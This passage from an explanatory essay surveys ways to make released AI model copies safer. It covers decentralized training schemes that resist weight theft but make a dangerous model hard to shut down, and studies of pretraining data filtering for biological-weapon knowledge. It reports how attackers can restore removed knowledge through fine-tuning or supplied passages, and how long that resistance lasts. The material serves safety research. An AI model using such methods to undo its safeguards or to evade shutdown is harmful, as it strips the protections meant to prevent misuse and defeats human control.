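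Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two small language models, with half a billion and one billion parameters, and the models predicted text as well as before. With a change every 30 seconds, answers took about 3 per cent longer. When the researchers combined stages from different times, the resulting model was about as bad as an untrained one. Retraining it to a useful level took at least 60 per cent of the computing power needed to train a model from scratch.

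That would stop most individuals, but perhaps not a state or a large company. If the original cost $100 million to train, a thief would still save up to $40 million. Long and colleagues also simulated the whole network on a single machine and assumed that most participants were honest. They warn that their method prevents people from inspecting the weights or disabling the model, so it conflicts with readability, as Goertzel's scheme does.

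Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, had already argued that models of this kind would reduce malicious fine-tuning, because many participants would have to agree to any change. But he warned that the same feature makes a dangerous model harder to shut down. A few people can switch off a company's servers, but a model spread across thousands of machines keeps running as long as enough owners stay connected, which they have a financial reason to do.

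Long suggests that in an emergency during training, outsiders could join the network and deliberately ruin the model with bad contributions. This would work only if the network checked contributions imperfectly, so better security would remove the option. Goertzel's scheme has a more convenient way to stop the system. If a controller needs 6 of 10 nodes, any five can stop it by refusing to take part. But they would have to notice the danger and give up their income, and the unprotected parts of the system would keep running.

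### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another way to make copies safer is to keep the original from learning dangerous information. Developers usually train a model on almost everything they can collect and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge remains in the weights, so a little fine-tuning can make it accessible again. If developers remove the dangerous text before training, a defector has to supply the missing knowledge. This approach directly addresses the narrow capabilities that Goertzel's network can't protect against.

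O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They listed terms common in papers relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8 to 9 per cent of the total. A gentler version used a small language model to check the flagged documents for the last stage of training and keep the harmless ones. This filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

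The researchers tested the models on biology questions that stand in for truly dangerous knowledge. They had to clean up the test first, because a model could score 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice questions just by picking the longest answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version that didn't show them a list of options. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce their general abilities.

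The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a safeguard the researchers had added after training. So a developer who adapts a filtered model for an innocent purpose is unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

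The results are less reassuring about defectors. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can do that much can probably do more. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The biology test's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The cost might stop a lone amateur, but a government could easily afford it.

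Filtered models could also answer questions well about material they had never learned when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard after training largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find these passages could read them without the model's help. This is a fair reply for a weak model but much less so for an AGI, which could understand a difficult paper better than the person who found it.

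Later studies mostly agree that filtering makes it harder, but not impossible, to retrain a model to restore the removed knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took an attacker 13 times as much text as with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to make a finished model forget. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with suppressing medical knowledge during training. At one billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as with filtering alone.

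*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models pretrained on protein data with some protein families left out. Fine-tuning on the excluded families restored almost all the lost performance, although larger models needed more computing power. So filtering can delay someone who has the missing data without stopping them.

There is also some doubt about why filtering works. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Mathematically rearranging the unfiltered model's weights, without changing its answers, made it slower to retrain than the filtered one. Slow retraining therefore isn't proof of missing knowledge, and an attacker might find a rearrangement that speeds retraining up. The experiment used one set of models and a limited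 amount of retraining, so it doesn't show that filtering is useless.

Developers also have to recognise dangerous text among hundreds of millions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes steering dangerous knowledge into a particular set of weights during training, then deleting those weights. This should work better than filtering when developers fail to label some of the dangerous documents, because related knowledge tends to collect in the same weights.

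None of these methods would stop a defector from changing a system's goals. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text didn't reliably make models harder to turn toxic. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to help with harmful requests. In the earlier calculation about many holders, filtering would therefore reduce the harm an altered copy could do, but not the chance that somebody alters one.

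Filtering is also hard to reconcile with the aim of building an AGI, because a system that can learn almost anything a person can will be able to study biology after its release. And as with the filter the deepfake developers considered, one capable group could undo the protection and publish the result for everyone else.
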